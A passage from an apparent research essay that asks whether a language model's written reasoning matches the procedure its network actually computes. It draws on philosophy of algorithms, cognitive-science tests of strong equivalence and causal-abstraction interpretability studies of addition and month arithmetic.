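They also suggest that programs can express the same algorithm to different degrees. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) takes up this idea by looking for a distance between algorithms that reflects their internal logic as well as their outputs. Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, defines such a distance using transformations that rewrite programs. A transformation is allowed only if, for every program it might be applied to, the rewritten program computes the same function as the original. The complexity K(s) of a transformation s is roughly the length of the shortest program that carries it out. To find the distance from program i to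 program j, take every chain of allowed transformations that leads from i to j, note the most complex link in each chain, and choose the chain where that link is simplest:

d(i, j) = min over chains of max(K(s₁), …, K(sₙ))

Doubrovinski proves that for every function there are programs that compute it and are arbitrarily far apart. Simple edits can add the second program to the first as inactive text, one character at a time, but connecting the two also requires flipping a switch that makes this text active. That isn't an allowed transformation, because in most programs the inactive text computes something else. A transformation that flips the switch only when this is safe has to contain information about which programs are equivalent, and that makes it complex.

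For any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no program can calculate the distance or even estimate it roughly. The distance also gives odd results for textbook cases. Two programs can't be much further apart than the combined length of their shortest descriptions, so compact versions of mergesort and quicksort are always fairly close. The decision-tree programs are close too, because a simple transformation can raise k by one in programs of that form and leave all others unchanged. Repeating it leads from k = 1 to k = 63, and the distance depends on the hardest step, not the number of steps. Using a distance therefore replaces the yes-or-no question with the question of which distance to use, and Doubrovinski leaves open whether this one is the only natural choice.

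### Whether anyone needs an answer

Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, examines Robin Milner's 1971 proposal that two programs realise the same algorithm if each can simulate the other, going through the same important steps in the same order on the same data. Dean finds this hard to make precise. Requiring every step to match is too strict, but letting one step match any number of steps is too loose, because two programs could then pass by matching only at the beginning and the end. Grouping the steps sensibly requires already knowing which algorithm both programs implement.

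The requirements about order and data can also conflict. When two programs use mergesort on 3, 1, 4, 2, one might sort the half 3, 1 first while the other starts with the half 4, 2. We then can't match their steps so that both the order and the data agree. Computer scientists would normally accept both programs as mergesort.

Dean concludes that computer science manages without a criterion of identity for algorithms. People who study an algorithm mainly want to know whether it gives correct answers and how quickly, and they can find out by analysing one implementation. They rarely need to prove that two implementations share an algorithm. This reason doesn't apply to reasoning text, because its readers often want to know whether the model used the method it described. Cognitive scientists also needed a criterion when they asked whether a person and a program were strongly equivalent, meaning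 that both produce the same behaviour by the same algorithm over the same representations.

The online essay *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y* argues that some of these questions have no answer. In its terms, a task X reduces to a task Y if anyone with a machine that does Y could use it to do X with little extra work. If X and Y reduce to each other, the essay calls it meaningless to ask which one a machine is "really doing". On this view, a calculator adds numbers in the sense that people can use it to add numbers.

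One reader objected that two tasks rarely reduce to each other exactly. A video game engine uses shortcuts to reproduce the usual look of light in a scene, so someone who treats it as a simulation of light will make bad predictions about unusual materials. Another reader replied that people sometimes care about a machine's internals, not only what it can produce.

The criterion works better for tasks than for procedures. Recalling the sides of familiar triangles and calculating square roots are different tasks, since a list of familiar triangles doesn't include one with legs of 5 and 13. But two ways of calculating a root to the same precision perform the same task, as mergesort and quicksort do. If we extended the criterion to procedures, there would be no fact about which sorting method a program uses, even though we can check which comparisons it makes, such as whether it compares 4 with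 2.

### Choosing a grain and a purpose

Suppose a model writes that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6, because 48 divided by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, 18 divided by 12 leaves 6, and 12 divided by 6 leaves 0. The network might have reached 6 by these divisions, by repeated subtraction, or by factoring both numbers into primes (2·2·2·2·3 and 2·3·3) and multiplying the shared ones.

| What the network did | Same answer? | Same remainders in the same order? | Same arithmetic operations? |
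|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subtracted repeatedly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Used prime factors | Yes | No | No |

Whether the network that subtracts followed the stated procedure has a definite answer only once someone chooses a column. If the remainders are what matters, it did, and the network that used prime factors did not.

Which column to choose depends on the reader's purpose. A reader who wants to know whether 12 and 6 contributed to the answer needs only the remainders. A reader who wants to predict where the model will fail also needs the arithmetic, because a network that subtracts within a single pass could not fit the 500,001 subtractions that 1,000,001 and 2 require. Readers should choose before they look at the evidence. Otherwise, someone who hopes for a match can keep choosing coarser descriptions until only the answer is left to compare, and someone who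 doubts it can keep asking for more detail.

The written procedure is a description that the network either implements or doesn't, so comparing the two doesn't require the all-purpose relation Shore asked for, which would sort all possible programs into groups. To implement the description, the network must go through the steps in the text, but it can do any amount of unmentioned work in between. The same network may implement other descriptions too, but given a rule for which internal states stand for 12 and 6, whether it implements this one is a question of fact.

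## How cognitive science tested whether two systems use the same process

Cognitive scientists similarly asked whether people and computer programs solve problems in the same way. They could not directly observe the procedure a person used, so they devised tests that rely mostly on behaviour. Researchers can apply most of these tests to a language model's stated steps, although the way the models run weakens some of the tests.

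### Weak and strong equivalence

Psychologists call extensional equivalence "weak equivalence." Strongly equivalent systems also use the same algorithm over the same representations. Dawson's *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (2022) illustrates the difference with ELIZA, a 1960s chat program. Some users were hard to convince that it wasn't human, though it only fitted their sentences into templates.

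Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines strong equivalence more strictly. Each intermediate state of one procedure must match exactly one state of the other, and matching states must lead to matching states. Buller takes an example from the philosopher Flanagan, in which a computer gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It might be computing

(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n

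or the same product plus (2n − n). No input can distinguish the two. Flanagan suggests that we should probably accept both as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller disagrees, because a computer that doubles n and then subtracts n passes through different states from one that simply adds n.

Counting states in this way requires deciding what a single step is. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn addresses this problem in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition* (1984). A system's functional architecture is the set of operations it can perform directly, which Pylyshyn treats as primitive. An algorithm runs directly on a system only if the system has a primitive operation for each of the algorithm's elementary steps.

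Pylyshyn gives the example of looking up an entry in a table. Some computers can fetch an entry by its name, so a suitable method takes about the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that stores symbols along a tape, has no such operation. It can imitate the method, but the number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries. So Pylyshyn wouldn't say that the Turing machine runs the same algorithm directly.

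We don't know what the primitives are in people, but we know a language model's because engineers built them in. They are mostly multiplications and additions. If each written step, such as "take the square root", had to be one of these built-in operations, almost every chain-of-thought would fail the test. But in Pylyshyn's account, a system can emulate a machine with different primitives, and the emulated machine can run the algorithm directly. A network could therefore follow the written procedure if some group of its operations reliably worked together as "take the square root". Researchers would have to show that such a group exists.

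### Problems that take longer

If two systems use the same procedure, they should find the same problems hard. Psychologists call this relative complexity evidence, and they usually measure it with reaction times. In a well-known experiment by Saul Sternberg, people saw a list of one to six digits and then a single digit, and had to decide whether it had been on the list. They might have searched their memory of the list to the end every time, or stopped when they found a match. When the digit was on the list, the two methods need different numbers of comparisons:

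| Digits on the list | Search to the end | Stop at a match (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.5 |

When the digit wasn't on the list, people would have checked the whole list under either method. People who stopped at a match would have checked only about half the list on average when the digit was there, so each extra digit should have added half as much time to "yes" answers as to "no" answers. Sternberg found that it added about the same time to both, which suggests that people searched to the end even after finding a match, although this seems wasteful.

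Pylyshyn turns the idea into a criterion called complexity equivalence. It compares how the number of steps in each process changes with the input, since the total depends on the machine. A fixed series of steps can count as one larger operation, but a loop that runs more times for some inputs can't. By this standard, Euclid's algorithm by division differs from the version by subtraction if each division takes a fixed number of steps, because the number of subtractions needed to replace one division depends on the numbers.

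Complexity equivalence reveals little about a single forward pass, because a standard transformer does the same amount of arithmetic for any two questions with the same number of tokens. A person who adds by carrying should take longer over 36 + 59 than over 33 + 54, which needs no carrying, but the network's running time would be the same for both even if it also carried. By this criterion, the whole pass would count as one primitive operation, whatever happened inside it.

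A model takes longer when it writes more steps, but this only measures the length of the visible text. A busy server may also cause the delay. Pylyshyn similarly warns that a computer can take longer simply because a disk arm has farther to travel.

Accuracy is a better measure of difficulty here, and Dawson notes that psychologists use it too. Suppose a model's stated method is to add column by column, and a researcher makes it answer without writing any steps. If it does add this way, it should make more mistakes on sums where a carry passes through many columns, such as 99,999 + 1, than on sums with no carry, such as 54,321 + 1. If it doesn't, that counts against the stated method, unless both kinds of sum are too easy to cause mistakes or the model has memorised the answers. More mistakes on the carrying sums wouldn't confirm the method, because those sums may just have been rarer in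 its training.

### Revealing mistakes

The kind of mistake can be more informative than the number. Dawson describes a study in which people had to identify letters they saw briefly. They mistook E for F or L more often than they mistook F or L for E. This makes sense if people recognise letters by collecting their strokes, since someone who misses the lowest stroke of an E is left with an F. There is no obvious reason why comparing whole shapes for overall similarity would produce more errors in one direction than the other.

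Pylyshyn describes research on children's subtraction that relied entirely on errors. Mistakes that looked random and careless turned out to follow detailed rules. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will get 45 for 52 − 17 and make predictable mistakes on other problems.

The same approach can test a model's claim that it adds by carrying. If the model sometimes forgets the carry, it should answer 85 for 36 + 59, which is ten too low. A model that estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately could be ten too low or ten too high, so a forgotten carry would not easily explain an answer of 105. Researchers would need many errors to see this pattern, and capable models make few errors on short sums. Models also learn from text that contains human mistakes, so they might reproduce a typical human error without using the procedure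 that causes it in people.

Buller objects more generally that errors are outputs, and weakly equivalent theories agree on every output, including the wrong ones. Researchers therefore can't use errors to choose between two theories that predict all the same errors. They can still rule out a theory whose predicted errors don't match the observed ones, which is often what they need when testing one stated procedure.

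### Intermediate states

If two systems follow the same procedure, they should pass through the same intermediate states. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon looked for these states by asking people to think aloud while solving puzzles and then studying the transcripts, a method they called protocol analysis. One puzzle was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. A solver might begin by noticing that the last column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 is carried. The next column is then L + L + 1, so R is odd.

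Newell and Simon turned one participant's transcript into a graph with 238 nodes, each representing what the person knew at some point. They used the graph to derive 14 rules for moving between these states, then built a program that used the rules. According to Dawson, the program accounted for about 80% of the graph. They could not have tested a program this way if it only printed the right digits.

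Pylyshyn warns that people leave out states and may add rationalisations. A gap in a transcript therefore doesn't show that the person went straight from one state to the next.

A chain-of-thought resembles one of these transcripts, and it could supply the same kind of evidence if its steps matched states inside the network. Researchers can't check that match from the text alone, but they can sometimes read intermediate answers directly from the network, which Newell and Simon couldn't do with a brain. Even if they find the 13 from the triangle problem, the network might have computed it without using it.

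### Cognitive penetrability

Pylyshyn proposed a further test of whether an operation is primitive. Primitive operations are fixed, so they shouldn't change in meaningful ways when a person learns something new or adopts a different goal. An operation that does change is "cognitively penetrable", and theorists have to break it down further.

Dawson gives the example of an experiment on mental images by the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, who asked people to memorise a map, picture it, and scan from one place to another. They took longer when the places were farther apart, and Kosslyn concluded that mental images have a built-in spatial extent. Liam Bannon reproduced the result, then asked people for the compass direction of the second place from the first, instead of asking them to press a button when they "arrived". Distance no longer affected how long they took. Kosslyn's participants may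 have taken longer because they believed that scanning a greater distance should take longer.

One could try this on the line "25 + 144 = 169" by adding to the prompt that a famous mathematician thinks the sum is 170. If the model then writes 170, the step isn't a fixed addition, because someone's opinion can alter it. But the network may still have computed 169 internally and written 170 because of the prompt. We can't tell from the text alone whether the prompt changed the addition or only the reported answer, just as Kosslyn's first experiment couldn't distinguish scanning an image from acting out what scanning should be like.

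The criterion is also less useful for a language model than for a person. It is meant to find the primitive operations, and we already know those of a network. No prompt changes how the network multiplies two numbers, but almost any larger operation might change with the prompt. So the test may rule out "addition" as a primitive without revealing which groups of multiplications carry it out.

### People's reports of their own reasoning

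Long before anyone asked whether language models can describe their own reasoning, psychologists were asking the same question about people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't say what influenced their judgements, even when they feel sure they can.

In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair they thought was the best quality and explained their choice. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have played a part, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried glance.

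Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behavior by judging which causes would be plausible. Buller describes their evidence, which was that people who had only read about an experiment predicted the same influences that its participants reported. A model that adds two numbers in an unusual way and then describes the schoolbook method may similarly be giving the explanation that anyone would expect.

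The stocking experiment shows less than people often conclude from it. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some participants might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper could accurately report comparing the texture of the stockings without knowing that position had biased the comparison. Similarly, an incomplete chain-of-thought could still describe the model's steps correctly.

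Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980. As Buller summarises the reply, when people deliberately work through a task, traces of the process are in their short-term memory, so they can report it as it happens and the conclusions about unreliable reports would not apply. Thinking aloud while solving DONALD + GERALD differs from explaining a choice of stockings afterwards, when the relevant information may be gone or may never have been in memory. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that their studies didn't rule out accurate reports, for example from people interrupted during the process.

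This favours reasoning written before an answer over an explanation requested later. But the reason for trusting such reasoning in people only partly applies to language models. A person thinking aloud reports a thought already in memory, and could usually continue the task without talking. A model's text is itself the working state, so if the model writes 169 and then uses it, that number is a real intermediate result even if the text misdescribes how the model got it.

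### The protocol algorithm and the charge of circularity

A researcher can extract a procedure from a think-aloud transcript, as Newell and Simon did with their 14 rules. Chow (1994), in *Cognitive Science and Psychology*, calls this procedure the protocol algorithm and says that it explains the person's mental activity in Pylyshyn's model of the mind. The researcher compares it with a theoretical or "analytic" algorithm. Strong equivalence between the two counts as a sign that the theory is valid.

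Chow argues that psychologists may not find strong equivalence useful, because it doesn't protect a theory from being circular. Researchers build a theory from the same data they use as evidence for it. They have no justification for treating the protocol algorithm as the standard the theory should meet. The data, the standard and the theory all depend on one another. Chow adds that nobody knows what the mind's primitive operations are, which makes strong equivalence hard to establish.

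The DONALD puzzle shows the problem, since Newell and Simon derived their rules from one participant's graph and then scored the program against that same graph. The comparison was still informative, because fourteen rules might have failed to reproduce most of a graph with 238 nodes, and they did fail on about a fifth of it. A harder test would use the rules to predict what the same person would say about a new puzzle. That would avoid reusing the data, but it would still judge the rules by the person's remarks. If those remarks misdescribed the person's thinking in the same way each time, the rules would predict the remarks and still be wrong about the thinking.

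The triangle chain gives us a protocol algorithm: square the two legs, add the squares, take the square root, and add up the sides. If a program that follows these steps matched every line the model writes for a hundred new triangles, that would show that the model consistently describes one method. To show that the network uses this method, a researcher would need evidence that doesn't come from the text, such as the mistakes the model makes when it has to answer without writing out the steps.

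### Can behaviour be enough?

Buller argues that behavioural evidence can't show which of two rival computational theories is right unless the theories include claims about the brain. Both theories predict the same outputs, so the evidence has to concern the steps between input and output. Errors don't distinguish the theories if both predict the same ones. People's reports of their own reasoning may be unreliable, and even accurate reports are too coarse. A student who says "I noticed that I could apply this rule of logic" hasn't described the elementary steps involved in noticing this. Reaction times are the remaining kind of behavioural evidence.

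We can infer the number of steps from reaction times only if we know how long each step takes. Suppose people take longer over problem A than over problem B. A takes 14 steps and B takes 8 in one theory, and the reverse in a rival theory. The result favours the first theory if every step takes the same time, but Buller cites figures of 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds for a neuron to fire, depending on its type. If each step of A took 0.5 milliseconds and each step of B took 0.2, the rival theory would predict 4 milliseconds for A and 2.8 for B, which also fits the result.

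One response is that this would be an unlikely coincidence if it happened every time, in every person. Buller agrees, but argues that we can expect regular timing only if each type of computational step corresponds to a type of brain state. Even that correspondence is enough only when the longer procedure contains all the steps of the shorter one. In other cases, each theory has to specify which brain states carry out which steps, so that researchers can estimate how long the whole sequence should take.

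The best reply draws on Pylyshyn, who points out that no science has enough observations to rule out every alternative theory. One could defend a flat earth by changing enough physical laws. Scientists reject such theories because they need a new adjustment for each new observation, and the rival above would likewise need a new assumption about speed for each new pair of problems. Pylyshyn also finds it plausible that an elementary mental operation takes about the same time each time it occurs. This assumption is weaker than what Buller asks for, because different types of brain event could have the same duration. Researchers can test it by checking whether conclusions from reaction times agree with those from other methods.

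The history of colour vision supports this reply, because behavioural evidence led scientists to the right theory well before anyone could observe the receptors. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz promoted the theory that people see colour using three kinds of receptor, though he admitted that there was no anatomical evidence for it. The theory became widely accepted because it explained how colours mix and why some people are colour-blind. Biologists identified the receptors in the twentieth century.

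A psychologist who heard Buller's argument objected that real competing theories never make exactly the same predictions. Buller accepted this but said his concern was the logic of confirmation. Both points seem right. Behaviour can be evidence for one specific procedure over another, such as carrying digits over estimating the total, but it can't rule out every other procedure that would produce the same behaviour.

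Researchers can record every internal state of a language model and propose which ones stand for the 169 and the 13, which is what Buller wanted from neuroscience. Buller saw that a theorist could rescue a failed theory by revising such an assignment after seeing the results. He thought the laws of neuroscience would limit these revisions, since some sequences of brain states are impossible. For a network, researchers have to set the limits themselves by deciding which assignments to allow.

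## Matching stated steps to internal causes

A researcher who thinks a network added 6 and 9 on its way to 95 has to say which internal states represent the 15. Researchers can test that choice with causal abstraction. They treat the stated procedure and the network as two systems of causes and effects, and check whether changing one has the same consequences as making the corresponding change to the other. This is the most exact criterion available for "same procedure", but researchers have to make several choices before applying it.

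### From written steps to a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value. Variables that depend on that variable may then change, and the others stay the same.

Suppose a language model answers 95 to 36 + 59 in a single forward pass and later explains: "6 + 9 is 15, so write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, so the answer is 95." To turn this explanation into a causal model, we make each result a variable and treat the numbers behind it as its causes:

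- Ones total: 6 + 9 = 15
- Last digit: the 5 in 15
- Carry: the 1 in 15
- Tens digit: 3 + 5 + carry = 9
- Answer: the tens digit followed by the last digit, 95

This is procedure A. Procedure B estimates the rough size of the sum, about 92, and separately works out that the last digit is 5. It then picks the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5, which is 95. Both procedures are idealised illustrations, not measurements, though B resembles a simplified version of the method researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

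We can distinguish A from B by changing the sum of the ones digits during the calculation. In 36 + 59, that sum is 15. Suppose we replace it with 5, the sum of the ones digits in 31 + 54. A then has no 1 to carry, so it gets a tens digit of 3 + 5 = 8 and an answer of 85. B still gives 95 because it uses only the last digit of the sum, which is 5 in both cases.

In an interchange intervention, researchers set an internal variable to the value it would have had on another input, then observe the output. If they did this to a network and it answered 95, that would count against A but wouldn't confirm B, because the network would also answer 95 if the changed states had no effect. Setting the ones total to 6, its value for 32 + 54, would separate all three possibilities.

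| Source of the ones total | A predicts | B predicts | If the changed states have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 + 54 | 85 | 95 | 95 |
| 32 + 54 | 86 | 96 | 95 |
| 48 + 17 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The last swap is useless, because 8 + 7 is also 15.

### The alignment map and the abstraction condition

To make such a swap in a network, researchers need an alignment map, a rule that specifies which internal states stand for which variable and how to read that variable's value from them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example using a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in the first pair match, does the same for the second pair, and then compares the two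 results.

Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that does this. If the first pair of objects has the codes x₁ and x₂, one unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). The two units have equal values only when the objects match. The map therefore assigns the variable "first pair matches" to both units together, and the variable is true when their values are equal. Some later units don't correspond to any variable, which the theory allows.

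The network implements the algorithm under a given map if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in an agreed set. L is the network, or low-level system, and H is the algorithm. L_i is the network after the intervention i, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. "Run" means letting a system compute all its values, and τ translates the network's values into those of the algorithm. In words, translating the result of a low-level intervention must give the result of the translated intervention.

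For procedure A, the left side means pasting the internal states for "ones total" from a run on 31 + 54 into a run on 36 + 59, then translating the result. The right side means setting the ones total to 5 in the causal model, which gives 85. If the network answers 95, the two sides differ, so the network doesn't implement A under that map. L can be a single forward pass, as here, or the whole generation. If L is the whole generation, its variables include the written tokens, and researchers can intervene by editing the text.

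Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the hand-built one. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned the matching task, in which researchers found no set of individual units that represented "first pair matches". They found the variable only after rotating the space of internal values, which means describing the same values along different axes. For example, the variable might correspond to the sum of two units' values, and a rotation can make that sum a single coordinate. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation by adjusting the axes until swapping values along them produces the answers that the algorithm predicts. Because the search is fitted to those answers, researchers have to check the result on pairs of inputs that it didn't use.

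### Does a rock add numbers?

On one early philosophical account, a physical system implements a computation if its successive states map onto the computation's successive states. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose a rock warms up over a morning. We can let its state at nine o'clock stand for "ones total 15", its state at ten for "carry 1" and its state at eleven for "answer 95". The rock has then gone through steps of procedure A in the right order, and with enough labels it could go through the steps of any program.

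This argument fails because the labels don't meet the abstraction condition. If the rock implemented A, one of its states would stand for a ones total of 5, and putting the rock in that state at nine would lead to the state for 85 at eleven. The labels describe only what happened that morning, and nothing about the rock makes these further claims true. Chalmers gave a similar reply in the 1990s, requiring a separate part of the system for each component of the computation's state, with matching causal relations between the parts. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to define exactly when causal relations match. Under their principle of "no computation without abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, possibly after a change of axes or some other re-description.

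How much this rules out depends on which re-descriptions are allowed. Without limits, one network can fit many procedures, which is a stronger form of the old problem. Geiger and colleagues give a mild example, a circuit that also solves the matching task. It checks the first pair and then computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part of the circuit represents whether the second pair matches, but the other two results determine it. For instance, if the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match too. A map can therefore recover the missing variable, although intervening on a single variable of the algorithm may require rewriting several of the circuit's rules at once.

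Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that this circuit follows the obvious algorithm if the aim is only to explain and control behaviour on one fixed task, though many people would deny it. They want stricter maps between algorithm and circuit when the aim is to predict what the system will do in new situations. Suppose a child learns the task with shapes and faces. If the child checks each pair and compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with up and down arrows too, as long as the child can tell them apart. A far-fetched map gives no reason to expect this kind of success with new inputs.

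The stricter standard seems right for reasoning text. Someone who reads that a model carried the one will expect it to carry when other sums require it. A map that recovers the carry only by deducing it from the finished answer does not support that expectation.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks almost never satisfy the condition for every swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, therefore extend the theory to approximate matches. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

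accuracy = correct predictions / swaps tested

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) gives an example of adding three numbers. For 4 + 2 + 8, an algorithm that adds the first two numbers and then the third gets 6 and then 14. For 3 + 9 + 7, the first two numbers add up to 12. Replacing the 6 in the first calculation with this 12 should therefore change the answer from 14 to 20. If the network also answers 20 after the corresponding replacement, the prediction holds.

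*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables inside networks, swaps the model's internal value for the carry between two-digit addition problems. The ones digits in 17 + 25 produce a carry and those in 30 + 47 don't, so replacing the first problem's carry with the second's should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The benchmark leaves out sums the model gets wrong so that those mistakes don't affect the score.

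The abstraction condition compares all the variables of the algorithm, but this accuracy compares only final answers. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that the measure does not cover the algorithm's inner workings. Two algorithms that give the same answers after swaps therefore get the same score, however much their internal steps differ.

### Fourteen months or February?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) encountered and worked around this problem in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model might reach February by moving six places around an internal circle of twelve months, or by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.

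Researchers found internal states just past the middle of the network that represented the resulting month. When they swapped these states between month questions, the network gave the answer expected from the swap close to 100% of the time. This result is consistent with both procedures, because a state that held "14" and a state that held "February" would each make the network answer "February" to another month question.

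Feucht and colleagues therefore moved the states into ordinary addition problems. If the network uses the add-first procedure, it should answer 14 after a swap from "six months after August", whatever the addition problem was. Across the month questions, the network gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. States from questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. The reverse swap also worked. States from 6 + 8 made the network answer "February" to month questions, and these swaps succeeded about as often as the network normally answers month questions correctly.

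An accuracy of 60% is good evidence that the network adds first, because we wouldn't expect a network that went straight to the month to produce 14. If Llama wrote "August is month 8, and 8 + 6 = 14, which is 2 after subtracting 12, so February", this evidence would support the steps up to 14 but not the subtraction, since the network might convert 14 to February in some other way.

### How many variables have to match

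Researchers often test one variable at a time. Finding an internal variable that matches the carry in a written addition supports the step about carrying, but it doesn't show how the network got the last digit. To support a claim about the whole written procedure, researchers have to find an internal counterpart for each result in the text and show that the counterparts affect one another as the text describes. For example, the ones total has to determine the carry, and the carry has to affect the tens digit.

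Even a successful swap can be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Rotations alone had failed to find it, so they used a slightly more flexible map and found a feature that behaved as the algorithm predicts. When they swapped in "no carry" for 27 + 64, the model's answer changed from 91 to 81.

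The feature combined two unrelated directions in the space of internal values. One separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other could push the answer up or down by ten. The map had linked them, so swapping the carry information moved the network along the second direction. When Sutter and colleagues removed both directions, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random directions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that normal addition doesn't depend on the feature, though not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

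With the same kind of map, they could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule no competent English speaker follows. So a high score shows that researchers can steer the network as if it followed the algorithm. To show that the network follows the algorithm without being steered, they also need evidence such as the effect of removing the feature. Sutter and colleagues add that their result doesn't rule out a genuine carry, which the network might represent in a way that these maps can't capture.

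### What 70% accuracy means

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or could be completely misleading. The two ways of adding 36 and 59 show that the latter is possible. Suppose a network uses procedure B, and a researcher tests whether it has procedure A's "last digit" by swapping in each digit from 0 to 9 and changing nothing else. Procedure A keeps its tens digit of 9, so it predicts 90 to 99. The network gives the number nearest to 92 with the swapped-in last digit.

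| Digit swapped in | A predicts | A network that uses B answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 90 to 96 | 90 to 96 |
| 7 | 97 | 87 or 97, which are equally near |
| 8 | 98 | 88 |
| 9 | 99 | 89 |

A passes at least seven of the ten swaps, although the network never performs a carry. Only the remaining three digits are informative, and averaging over all ten swaps hides their results.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, suggest looking at which swaps fail. Using only inputs and correct answers, they trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to judge whether the formula "(p and q) or r" was true. This formula always has the same value as "(p or r) and (q or r)", so the network could have computed either one.

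The researchers found a state in the network that seemed to represent the final answer. Swapping it between inputs gave the predicted result about 78% of the time. They then sorted the inputs into groups within which nearly every swap worked. In one group, p and q were never both true, so the answer depended only on r. The state apparently carried r, which matches the answer for these inputs but not for all inputs. If p, q and r are each true half the time, a state that carried only r would pass about 81% of random swaps, so the 78% score isn't surprising.

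Li and colleagues used this to guide their search and found another state that represented "p and q" almost perfectly. Further sorting separated p from q. Only the first formula computes "p and q" as a step, so they concluded that the network used that formula.

The method also helps identify the inputs for which a hypothesis holds. Li and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, descriptions of ten people filling containers with drinks, then asked who had filled a particular one. Earlier researchers had proposed that the network finds the name by its position in the list. This hypothesis predicted the results of swaps well when the person was among the first three or was the last, but poorly for positions in between. The researchers then used a simple rule based on these positions to sort new inputs. Swaps between two inputs that the rule placed in the successful group gave the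 predicted answer about 90% of the time.

### Combining several causal models

If no single procedure fits every input, researchers can assign different procedures to different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues call the result a combined causal model. In such a model, a network that adds three numbers might start by adding the first two when the first number is small, and the last two when it is larger.

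Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could find each number separately in the first four layers, but only the total by the eleventh. In the layers between, no informative model of the computation fitted all the inputs. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because the network has no access to the third number when it processes the second.

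To build a combined model, Pîslar and colleagues chose a target accuracy and looked for the largest set of inputs on which one of the simple models reached it. They set those inputs aside and repeated the search with the rest. They assigned any leftover inputs to a trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the answer itself. This model always passes, but it gives no information about how the network got the answer. They therefore measure the strength of a hypothesis by the share of inputs that the simple models cover.

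Requiring higher accuracy reduces the share of inputs a model can explain. On a second task, which involved 64 short logical expressions, individual models could explain at most half the inputs if every swap had to succeed, while one combination of models explained 75% and another 88%. When Pîslar and colleagues required only 80% accuracy, individual models explained all the inputs, so combining them added nothing.

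A combined model can fit too easily, because researchers choose which inputs go with which model after seeing which swaps succeed. With enough models and small enough groups, some models would fit their groups by luck. This matters less when a task has only 64 or 1,000 possible inputs and researchers can test them all. For larger tasks, they need a rule that sorts new inputs correctly. Li and colleagues tested for this with the list of drinks.

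The network may use a single procedure even if several models are needed to describe it. Pîslar and colleagues looked at one layer at a time, and at a given layer the network may have finished the first addition for some inputs but not for others because it follows the same procedure at different speeds. To find out whether this is so, researchers would have to check whether the missing sum appears in a later layer.

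A language model may use different procedures for similar problems, so the same explanation can be true for one answer and false for another. For example, a model might carry a digit when it adds 36 and 59 but recall the answer to 25 + 25. If it says it carried in both cases, measuring how often its explanations are accurate across many sums won't show which of the two is true.

### When a coarse match is enough

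A perfect score may not show how a network adds. Any network that adds correctly matches the trivial causal model "take two numbers and produce their sum". If a network also matches a model with one more variable, the last digit, then it works out that digit as a distinct result, which affects the answer. But A and B both do this, so the match doesn't show that the network carries the one.

It supports only the narrower claim that the last digit contributed to the answer. To test for carrying, researchers need a variable for the carry and swaps for which A and B give different answers, such as the one from 32 + 54.

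## Why one network can fit several procedures

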